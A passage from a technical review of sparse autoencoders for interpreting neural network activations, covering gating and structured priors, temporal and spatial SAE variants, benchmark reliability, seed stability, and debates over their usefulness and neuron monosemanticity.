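Baker and Li suggest another option, which is to put the noise in the decision about whether a latent is active and compute its value separately. They point to the hard-concrete gate that Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, developed for removing weights and neurons from networks. The gate is a random number g between 0 and 1 that multiplies whatever it controls. If t is a learned score and u is uniform between 0 and 1, then

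s = sigmoid(1.5 (t + ln(u/(1 − u))))

g = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The second line stretches s slightly beyond the interval from 0 to 1 and then clips it back to that interval, so g can be exactly 0 or 1. At t = 0, each happens 17% of the time, and g lies in between otherwise. At t = −3, the gate is closed (g = 0) 80% of the time. The numbers 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1 come from fixed settings that later work such as *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) also uses.

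The probability that the gate is open has a simple formula, sigmoid(t + 1.6), and it changes smoothly with t. An SAE with such gates could therefore use the loss

‖x − D(g ⊙ v)‖² + λ Σⱼ sigmoid(tⱼ + 1.6)

where v contains the latents' values, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the encoder computes both t and v from the input. The penalty is the expected number of active latents, so it does not shrink their values. The reconstruction error gives t a gradient whenever a gate is partly open. JumpReLU needs a substitute derivative for its threshold, while here the gradient is an unbiased estimate for the loss averaged over the noise. Louizos and colleagues show that their loss is a special case of variational inference with a spike-and-slab prior, so this design would be closely related to Tonolini and colleagues' model, but with exact zeros during training and no noise in the values.

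Louizos and colleagues learned one score per neuron and used it for all inputs, so their gates prune neurons permanently, as a VAE prunes its latents. A sparse code would need a separate score for each latent on each input, which Baker and Li did not test.

Random sampling could be difficult with large dictionaries. With 32,768 latents, a 0.1% chance of opening each unneeded gate would activate about 33 extra latents on every pass, as many as some SAEs use in total. Switching off the noise after training, as Louizos and colleagues do, removes these extra latents but creates a mismatch with training. Without noise, a gate closes completely when its score t is below −2.4, but a gate with that score was open in 31% of training passes. The decoder would therefore have learned to rely partly on latents that are no longer active.

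## Priors that link latents across time, space and hierarchy

The inputs to an SAE are usually successive tokens of a text or adjacent patches of an image, and a topic or an object tends to span many of them. The standard losses do not use this structure. Lubana and colleagues proved that the priors corresponding to these losses treat the codes of different tokens as independent, and Mencattini and colleagues extended the argument to image patches.

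### The independence result

For a text of T tokens, an L1 SAE minimises

Σₜ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ Σₜ ‖zₜ‖₁

In the MAP reading, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior, up to scale. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−β‖zₜ‖₁)

The joint density has one factor per token, which makes the codes independent. All the factors are the same function, so the codes also share one distribution.

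TopK's prior is constant when every code has at most k non-zero latents, and zero otherwise. The whole text meets this condition exactly when each token does, so the prior is again a product:

p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ 1[‖zₜ‖₀ ≤ k]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. JumpReLU's L0 penalty factorises in the same way as L1. BatchTopK is a partial exception, because a token that uses many latents leaves fewer for the rest of the batch. But its limit applies only to the batch's total, so it makes no difference which tokens are neighbours.

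Mencattini and colleagues point out that shuffling an image's patches together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. If a latent for grass has the value 1 on ten patches, it adds 10λ to the loss whether those patches form a lawn or lie scattered across the image.

Codes can be dependent even under an independent prior, because the activations already contain information about their context and similar activations get similar codes. The prior should matter most when several codes explain an activation about equally well and its neighbours could have determined which code to choose.

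Activations at different positions in an input are far from independent. Lubana and colleagues projected a token's activation onto the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens, and the projection explained up to 80% of the variance. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, 500 random directions would explain about 22%. The activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which they vary locally, also rose steadily with position in the text, whereas TopK uses the same number of active latents, k, for every token. For the image model DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image.

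### Groups, maps and sparse changes

Group sparsity, an older idea, links latents within one code. It divides the latents into groups and uses the penalty

λ Σ_g √(Σⱼ zⱼ²)

where the inner sum runs over the latents in group g. With groups of two, the code (1, 1, 0, 0) has a penalty of 1.41λ, because both active latents belong to the same group, while (1, 0, 1, 0) has a penalty of 2λ. L1 gives 2λ for both.

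In *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) made the groups overlap by arranging the latents on a grid and treating each latent's neighbourhood as a group. Nearby latents therefore tend to be active together even if their values are uncorrelated. On patches of natural images, the learned patterns formed a map in which neighbours had similar positions and orientations, much as in the visual cortex.

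SlowVAE links codes across time instead. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*. Each latent's prior is a Laplace distribution centred on its previous value:

p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) ∝ Πⱼ exp(−β|zₜ,ⱼ − zₜ₋₁,ⱼ|)

This penalises changes in a latent, so a latent can stay large without penalty. It also removes the rotation problem of a Gaussian prior. If an object's position changes by 1 and its colour stays the same, the penalty is β. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both latents change by 0.71, which raises the penalty to 1.41β. Klindt and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, sparse changes identify the factors even with a non-linear decoder.

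### Latents that persist through a text

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, brought temporal smoothness to SAEs. They reserve a fifth of the latents for high-level content. This group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and then all the latents reconstruct it together. An additional loss makes the group's codes similar for adjacent tokens. With s for cosine similarity and z′ᵢ for the code of the token before zᵢ, half of this loss is

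−(1/N) Σᵢ ln [exp(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ))]

and the other half compares in the opposite direction. The denominator includes tokens from other texts in the batch. Without it, a constant code would be ideal, because nothing is smoother. With it, a constant code makes every ratio 1/N, no better than guessing which token belongs with which.

On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, classifiers that used these codes identified the subject of exam questions much better than those that used ordinary SAE codes, and identified parts of speech about as well.

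Lubana and colleagues proposed Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each code into a predictable part p and a novel part n. An attention layer forms p as a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes n from what p leaves unexplained. Only n must be sparse, and the prior treats only n as independent across tokens. The current token helps set the attention weights, so p is not predicted from earlier tokens alone.

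On Gemma 2 2B, the method's normalised error was close to BatchTopK's. It was 0.139 against 0.152 on stories, 0.139 for both on web text, and 0.152 against 0.149 on code. To see what each part captured, the researchers separated the activations into slow and fast changes over time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of p was 0.75 to the slow changes and 0.18 to the fast ones. For the codes of ordinary SAEs, the figures were about 0.36 and 0.54.

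One experiment tested whether the language model uses p. The text was a random walk on a graph of nine words, so the model could learn the graph only from context. For four of the nine words, editing p to match a different word changed the model's predictions as the graph implied. No other code allowed such edits. Training was not always stable. On Llama models with TopK, n often encoded everything and p went unused, until the researchers switched to BatchTopK.

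Both methods decide in advance which part of the code should change slowly. The method in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* learns a separate timescale for each latent. The encoder produces sparse activations a, and each latent keeps a state h:

hₜ,ⱼ = cⱼhₜ₋₁,ⱼ + (1 − cⱼ)aₜ,ⱼ

The decoder reconstructs the input from h. At c = 0, the model is an ordinary SAE. At c = 0.9, a single activation of 10 gives states of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which halve about every seven tokens. At the maximum, c = 0.999, halving takes about 690 tokens. Activations cannot be negative, so when the subject changes, a slow latent has to fade instead of switching off at once.

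Most latents learned short timescales. The fraction of variance explained on Gemma 2 2B was 0.73, the same as BatchTopK's, with 22.6 activations per token compared with BatchTopK's 19.7. The state h has more non-zero entries than these activation counts, but reconstruction stayed within the range of standard SAEs when the decoder was limited to 20 of them. Classifiers that used latents in order from slowest to fastest recovered the subject of a passage almost as efficiently as classifiers whose latents the researchers had chosen with subject labels. Slow latents were harder to explain from individual passages, averaging a score of 0.79 compared with 0.89 for fast ones.

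### One code for a whole turn

A simpler approach is to average the activations over one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. Anthropic's interpretability team describes this approach in its June 2026 update, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) present it in full in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. With k = 128, a turn of 250 tokens has about 128 active latents to inspect instead of 32,000 separate activations.

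Averaging allows a latent to be active on tokens that are not adjacent. Der and colleagues report that conceptual latents in ordinary SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions, and a smoothness penalty would discourage this pattern.

In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a latent for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle.

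Averaging latents over a turn loses detail. A language model matched a list of active latents to the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones. But when it judged which list described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list in 77% of comparisons according to Anthropic's update, and in 79.7% according to the paper, which ranked ordinary latents by their peak activation. Part of this preference may come from the labels, because the model that wrote them saw whole turns for the turn-averaged latents but individual highlighted tokens for the ordinary ones, which encourages narrower descriptions.

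### Smooth and local codes for images

Mencattini and colleagues split the code of each image patch i into a smooth part sᵢ, which it shares with its neighbours, and a local part rᵢ, for edges and small objects. Their prior favours smooth codes that agree between neighbours and local codes that differ. With the usual Gaussian noise, taking the negative logarithm gives the Spatial-SAE loss:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D(sᵢ + rᵢ)‖² + λₛ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ‖₁ + λᵣ Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖₁ + η [Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²]

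The two sums of differences run over pairs of neighbouring patches. The constant κ is just large enough to keep the penalty on r non-negative, since otherwise training could lower the penalty indefinitely by exaggerating the contrasts.

For three patches in a row and κ = 3, a latent with the values (1, 1, 1) has a spatial penalty of 0 in s but 9η in r. A latent with the values (0, 1, 0) has a penalty of 2η in s but 3η − 2η = η in r. The loss therefore favors putting a broad region in the smooth code s and an isolated spot in the local code r.

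The smooth and local codes each have their own share of the dictionary. The encoder computes the smooth code from the neighbouring patches alone and the local code from what remains at the patch itself.

In synthetic tests with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings, averaged over four sparsity rules. It did better in all 300 settings with TopK and BatchTopK, and in about 257 with ReLU. But Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local streams separately in these comparisons, while the standard SAE received only their sum. In a related set of 159 settings, access to the two streams alone improved recovery over the standard SAE in 99% of settings. Adding the spatial penalty improved recovery further in 96% of settings at its lowest strength and in 64% at its highest.

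On real DINOv2 activations, the encoder had to separate the two parts itself. The table gives results for TopK on a set of labelled scenes. The F1 score measures how well the best latent for each object class matches that class's region, as a percentage of a trained linear classifier's score.

| Active latents per patch | TopK: variance explained | TopK: F1 | Spatial-SAE: variance explained | Spatial-SAE: F1 |
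|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 | 45.1% | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

With 16 active latents, Spatial-SAE gained 7.9 points of F1 and lost 18 points of explained variance, mostly in fine spatial detail. Standard TopK did not reach Spatial-SAE's F1 of 65.4 at any sparsity, so changing k alone does not produce the same gain. But much of the gain disappears at equal reconstruction. When both methods explain 61.1% of the variance, Spatial-SAE leads by three points of F1 and uses eight times as many active latents.

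### General and specific latents

Matryoshka SAEs order the latents from general to specific. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), who introduced them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries of increasing size. If m₁ < m₂ < … are the sizes, the reconstruction loss is

Σ_ℓ ‖x − D₁:ₘ z₁:ₘ‖², with m = m_ℓ

where D₁:ₘ and z₁:ₘ contain only the first m columns and latents. The first latents must therefore work without help from the later ones.

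This counters absorption. In the earlier example, silencing the general "starts with S" latent on the word "short" lowers the average L1 norm by 0.05 without increasing the reconstruction error. Suppose an inner dictionary contains only the general latent. Silencing it on "short" makes the inner reconstruction miss two features instead of one on 5% of inputs, which raises the inner error from 0.05 to 0.10. Absorption then lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.05λ but increases the reconstruction error by 0.05, so it reduces the total loss only if λ exceeds 1.

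The narrow inner dictionaries make hedging more likely, but they reduce reconstruction quality only slightly. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a two-level Matryoshka SAE explained 0.92 of the variance on Pythia-160M and 0.72 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.94 and 0.73 for BatchTopK.

The nested loss does not assign specific latents to general ones. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built that link into the network in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each top-level latent has a small SAE whose latents are its children, and this SAE runs only when the parent is active. If the latent for "short" is a child of "starts with S", the parent cannot turn off without turning off the child too. They reported better reconstruction and interpretability than with a flat SAE, and less computation, because most of the small SAEs do not run on any given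 input. But a tree gives each child only one parent, so the latent for "short" could not also be a child of a latent for adjectives.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

A single direction suits a concept that is present in some amount, but the hour of the day is cyclic. Suppose a network represents the hour as a point on a circle in a plane, and an SAE with non-negative latents may use only one latent per input. Seven evenly spaced decoder columns then leave an average of 6.4% of the squared length unexplained, and fourteen leave 1.7%. The SAE can keep reducing this error by adding latents that each cover a shorter part of the day, even though the network represents only one concept.

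Lubana and colleagues proved that if the data vary locally in more than k directions, an SAE with k active latents can keep its error low only by using different sets of latents for nearby points, because k fixed decoder columns span only k dimensions. Two almost identical activations can therefore have codes that look unrelated. The theorem concerns all the variation in the activations together, so it does not rule out capturing one circular concept with a few latents.

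In practice, it seems that latents with one direction each can cover a curved concept together, but that no single one reveals its shape. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped an SAE's latents by the similarity of their columns, and some groups reconstructed the days of the week or the months as a circle. In the nine-word experiment, the codes of ordinary SAEs only partly reflected the graph's layout. Mencattini and colleagues also cite *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) among works on concepts split across several latents.

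Group sparsity could keep such a concept together. If the group has two latents that can be negative, they can encode the angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ), and the group penalty is λ at every hour. An L1 penalty would vary between λ and 1.41λ and be lowest for the hours on the axes. But nothing fixes the axes within the group, so researchers would have to interpret the plane as a whole.

### When the prior creates the pattern

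A method that averages over time produces smooth codes from any data. If a latent in a Persistent SAE has c = 0.99, its state has a correlation of 0.99 between adjacent tokens even when its activations are independent across tokens. Smooth codes are therefore weak evidence that a language model tracks slowly changing features. The smoothness of p in Temporal Feature Analysis is weak evidence too, because p is an average over earlier tokens.

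Evidence from SAEs without a temporal prior is more convincing. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* first examined ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. After a latent fired, later activations stayed aligned with its column for longer in natural documents than in texts spliced together from unrelated sentences. Earlier latents also helped to reconstruct later tokens in natural documents, but latents taken from spliced texts did not. Latents with a larger learned c persisted longer on this independent measure of persistence. The preset high-level and low-level groups of Temporal SAEs did not differ clearly on the same measure, so assigning roles to latents in advance does not guarantee that they will perform those roles.

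For Spatial-SAE, the F1 score favours latents that fill whole regions, which is what the prior encourages. The smooth code can fill a real gap in an object, because its encoder does not receive the patch it describes. In a fairer test, a language model gave blinded ratings of whether each latent responded to the same thing across images, and these ratings improved for all four sparsity rules. Training on images with shuffled patches would be a stricter test, since any large regions in the codes would have to come from the prior.

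## What tests on trained networks show

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. *SAEBench* applies eight of these measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and are trained on activations from middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Later studies found that some of these measures are unreliable, which affects how the rankings should be interpreted.

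### What the measures test

Most papers on new SAE designs compare reconstruction error at a given L0. Loss recovered expresses the error through its effect on the language model. If H is the model's next-token loss with the original activations, H* the loss with the SAE's reconstructions in their place, and H₀ the loss with all the activations set to zero, then

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

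A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The other seven measures in *SAEBench* concern the latents:

| Measure | Procedure | A good score suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | one language model describes a latent, and a judge predicts from the description which texts activate it | people could understand the latent |
| Sparse probing | a classifier predicts a labelled concept from the k most relevant latents | a few latents capture the concept |
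| Absorption | researchers look for words on which a first-letter latent fails and others take over | general latents fire wherever they should |
| RAVEL | researchers copy selected latents from one word to another | latents separate related facts |
| Unlearning | researchers force latents for a subject to negative values | the model can lose one subject and keep others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | researchers delete latents for an unwanted cue from a biased classifier's input | a few latents contain the whole cue |
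| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | researchers delete the latents for one class and test classifiers for all classes | different classes use different latents |

In RAVEL, for example, researchers copy some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language its people speak. In SCR, researchers might train a classifier to recognise professions using examples in which every doctor is male. Deleting the latents for gender should then make the classifier better at recognising the professions themselves.

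### How the variants rank

On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealed and L1 SAEs. Between 100 and 500, all but the p-annealed and L1 SAEs were about equal. But Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at an L0 of 40 to 200. L1 SAEs were generally the weakest, but at an L0 above 200, the widest ones had the best accuracy when a classifier could use only one latent.

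Larger dictionaries show the same conflict. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption worsened, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Absorption lets an SAE use fewer latents without increasing its error, so a lower error at a given L0 can come from worse latents.

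Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. *SAEBench* suggests that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. It also found that no L0 was best for everything, and recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### Testing the tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these measures, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin had also contributed to *SAEBench*.

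The first check scored one published SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 latents deleted, the TPP score averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single comparison to be reliable. The sae-probes score with five latents averaged 0.800, and the necessary difference was only 0.008.

Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 latents deleted, both SCR and TPP fell as training continued, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With the usual ten latents deleted, SCR also fell for two of four SAEs.

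The third check used artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and added a perfect one, whose latents matched the 4,096 most common features exactly. With ten deletions, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 deletions, the rank correlation between SCR scores and the true quality of the dictionary was −0.64. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for the unwanted cue, so deleting ten also removes nine latents that the classifier may need.

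Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on most tasks that involved features within the SAE's capacity. But it could not distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' columns and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. Excluding them leaves three of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led: RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. The audit did not cover absorption. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but does not eliminate it.

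Small improvements are much harder to establish. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, and the differences between variants clearly exceeded chance on only seven of 34 scores. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including SCR with ten deletions, a different variant did best with each seed.

### SAEs with random parts

A measure of what an SAE has learned should give a low score to an SAE that was prevented from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines. One kept its decoder columns at their random starting values, and another did the same with its encoder rows. The third, the soft-frozen decoder, could change its columns as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. All other parts trained normally.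 The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing accuracy with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | not listed | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 (at 160) |

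The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The probing result is the most damaging, because a dictionary of random directions did as well as a learned one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

The soft-frozen results are less damaging than they look. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. The baselines with fully frozen parts did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL, so both measures respond to learning, although a high score on either doesn't show that the SAE has found the true features.

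Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery directly, using 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as recovery. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered three features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When the features varied widely in frequency, each design explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

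The space is so crowded that, by the same kind of estimate as for GPT-2 Small earlier, an encoder that took dot products with the true directions would select only about seven of the 20 correct latents. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

### When one direction dominates the score

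The share of variance explained can also mislead because some directions vary far more than others. In many language models, a few dimensions take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

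If w is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained fractions combine as

total = w × (unexplained on PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. The SAE reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly and left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, yet it explained 99.96% of the variance overall. The size of this effect depends on how researchers prepare the activations. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 was 10.9 times the overall unexplained fraction on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the normalised activations that the SAEs receive.

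Massive activations also distort the search for important latents. Researchers often rank latents by how much the language model's loss rises when they delete each one. For GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate is PC1 and the input is (10, 0). A single latent with the column (1, 0) can reconstruct it, but so can two latents with activations of 8.33 and the columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), because their second coordinates cancel. If k is large enough, TopK does not favor either solution, and different runs find different ones. Deleting the first of the two latents leaves (5, −6.7), with a large false signal in the second coordinate. The latent therefore looks important even though it represents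 nothing by itself. In four models, this loss of cancellation accounted for 88% to 100% of the average damage from deleting a top latent.

An L1 penalty does distinguish the two solutions, because the latents sum to 10 in one and 16.7 in the other. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The penalty, which later designs dropped to avoid shrinkage, thus also helped latents recur.

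Their preferred remedy is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred across seeds, and the error outside PC1 fell in every model tested. But the share of *all* latents that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain only a small part of the general disagreement between seeds.

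### Do different runs find the same latents?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations of Llama-3-8B with different seeds and found that only 30% of the latents were shared. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures how often each latent recurs across 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. A latent recurs in another SAE if that SAE has a column whose cosine similarity with the latent's own column is at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of them, and a tenth recurred in at most 5%.

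The type of SAE makes a large difference. All of these have 16,384 latents:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
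| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

L1 SAEs agree most with one another but reconstruct their inputs worst. Longer training makes TopK latents more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

Unstable latents mattered less to the language model. Deleting them did little harm to the reconstruction or to next-token predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as of stable latents. Their automatic explanations also mentioned fragments of words more often (39%, against 11% for stable latents). Delisle and Tan likewise found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence across all latents. Their finding that the most important latents recur least concerns the latents that share PC1, which make up only about 1% of a dictionary.

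Unstable latents rarely recur individually across runs, but the subspace they span does. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable columns also described the unstable columns of other runs well. A synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions suggests why. In that test, 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of columns can cover a plane about equally well.

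For GPT-2, this explanation is plausible but unproven. The effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of columns uses, was about 60% of the 768 available for the unstable columns and about 80% for the stable ones. A region with more than 450 dimensions is very different from a plane, and the researchers say that other mechanisms may produce some of the instability.

Locatello and colleagues found that disentangling models also depend heavily on the seed. The models' Gaussian prior does not determine the axes of the code, much as different columns can span the same plane. The sizes of the two effects cannot be compared, because Locatello and colleagues measured disentanglement scores and *Unstable Features* matches directions. However, an SAE's linear decoder and sparse code seem to fix many directions, and the remaining ambiguity is concentrated in certain latents.

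Researchers can also identify those latents without labels, whereas Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to choose good models without labels. *Unstable Features* pools latents from several runs, removes duplicates and builds a new dictionary from those that recur most. After brief tuning, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

Recurrence across seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than automated interpretability scores do. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights still had latents with high explanation scores, but very few of those latents recurred. A recurring latent can still be incorrect, because absorption lowers the training loss and so every run may learn the same absorbed latent.

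### Known concepts and unknown ones

Simpler methods have often beaten SAEs at practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers that used SAE latents with logistic regression on the raw activations. According to Chanin's summary, logistic regression won even when labels were scarce or wrong, or when the test data differed from the training data, which are conditions where sparse latents might have been expected to help. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure on a safety-related classification task and announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority.

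Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that steering with SAEs worked less well than prompting, or than steering with the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. A later reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes this.

In December 2025, the DeepMind team explained its wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving specific safety problems, measuring its progress with empirical tests.

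Unsurprisingly, a supervised classifier does better at detecting a known concept, because it can use any direction in the activations and is trained on examples labeled for that concept. An SAE learns its latents without those labels, and its reconstruction omits part of each activation.

The argument for SAEs is strongest when researchers don't yet know which concept to look for. An SAE can provide a latent that responds to Arabic script, or to wrong answers to a digit puzzle, without anyone having thought of that concept first. *SAEBench* barely tests this ability, and it acknowledges that its measures with labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of each SAE's latents.

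A convincing description of a latent is only a hypothesis about what the latent represents, because partly random SAEs also produce latents with convincing descriptions. Researchers can test the hypothesis by collecting labelled examples, training an ordinary classifier and checking what happens when they change the activations. The absence of a latent for a concept is even weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent that concept, because the dictionary may be too small or another latent may have absorbed it.

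### An autoencoder whose code is text

Someone has to interpret even a good latent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that avoids this step by using text as the code. Its paper, *Natural language autoencoders produce unsupervised explanations of LLM activations*, describes two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both models together to make the reconstruction accurate.

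This is still an autoencoder, but its code must be text, and it has no sparsity penalty. It needs no fixed dictionary, and a sentence can express how concepts relate, which a list of active latents cannot. But accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description here either, because the two models could in principle come to use words in ways that help the reconstructor and mislead a human reader. The paper reports that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations even though training rewarded only reconstruction. Partly random SAEs also produced plausible interpretations, so these descriptions need independent tests too.

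### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned the main reason for training SAEs. He argued that most neurons in large language models already have one central meaning, and that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the argument in a review of the debate.

Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B covered neuron "poles", apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with related offshoots, and another 7% had two related jobs. The remaining 2% to 4% were unexplained. He attributes most apparent mixtures of meanings to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning extends step by step to related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do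 it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also reinterprets the vision neuron that responds to cats and cars, a standard example of polysemanticity, as a detector of V shapes.

Some OpenAI employees called the work historic. Mowshowitz considers it a solid contribution that is overstated in places, and warns against treating 1.7% and 90% of neurons explained as directly comparable figures. He also quotes an observer's remark that interpretability researchers were much less excited than other people in the field.

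Part of the disagreement comes from combining the question of whether each neuron has a single meaning with the question of whether the network uses superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating them as one, and Bricken and colleagues had already produced polysemantic neurons without superposition. A network can also use superposition even if every neuron has a single meaning. All the neurons in a transformer write to a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so their output directions must overlap. Cammarata's count of neurons does not address this stream, on which many SAEs are trained.

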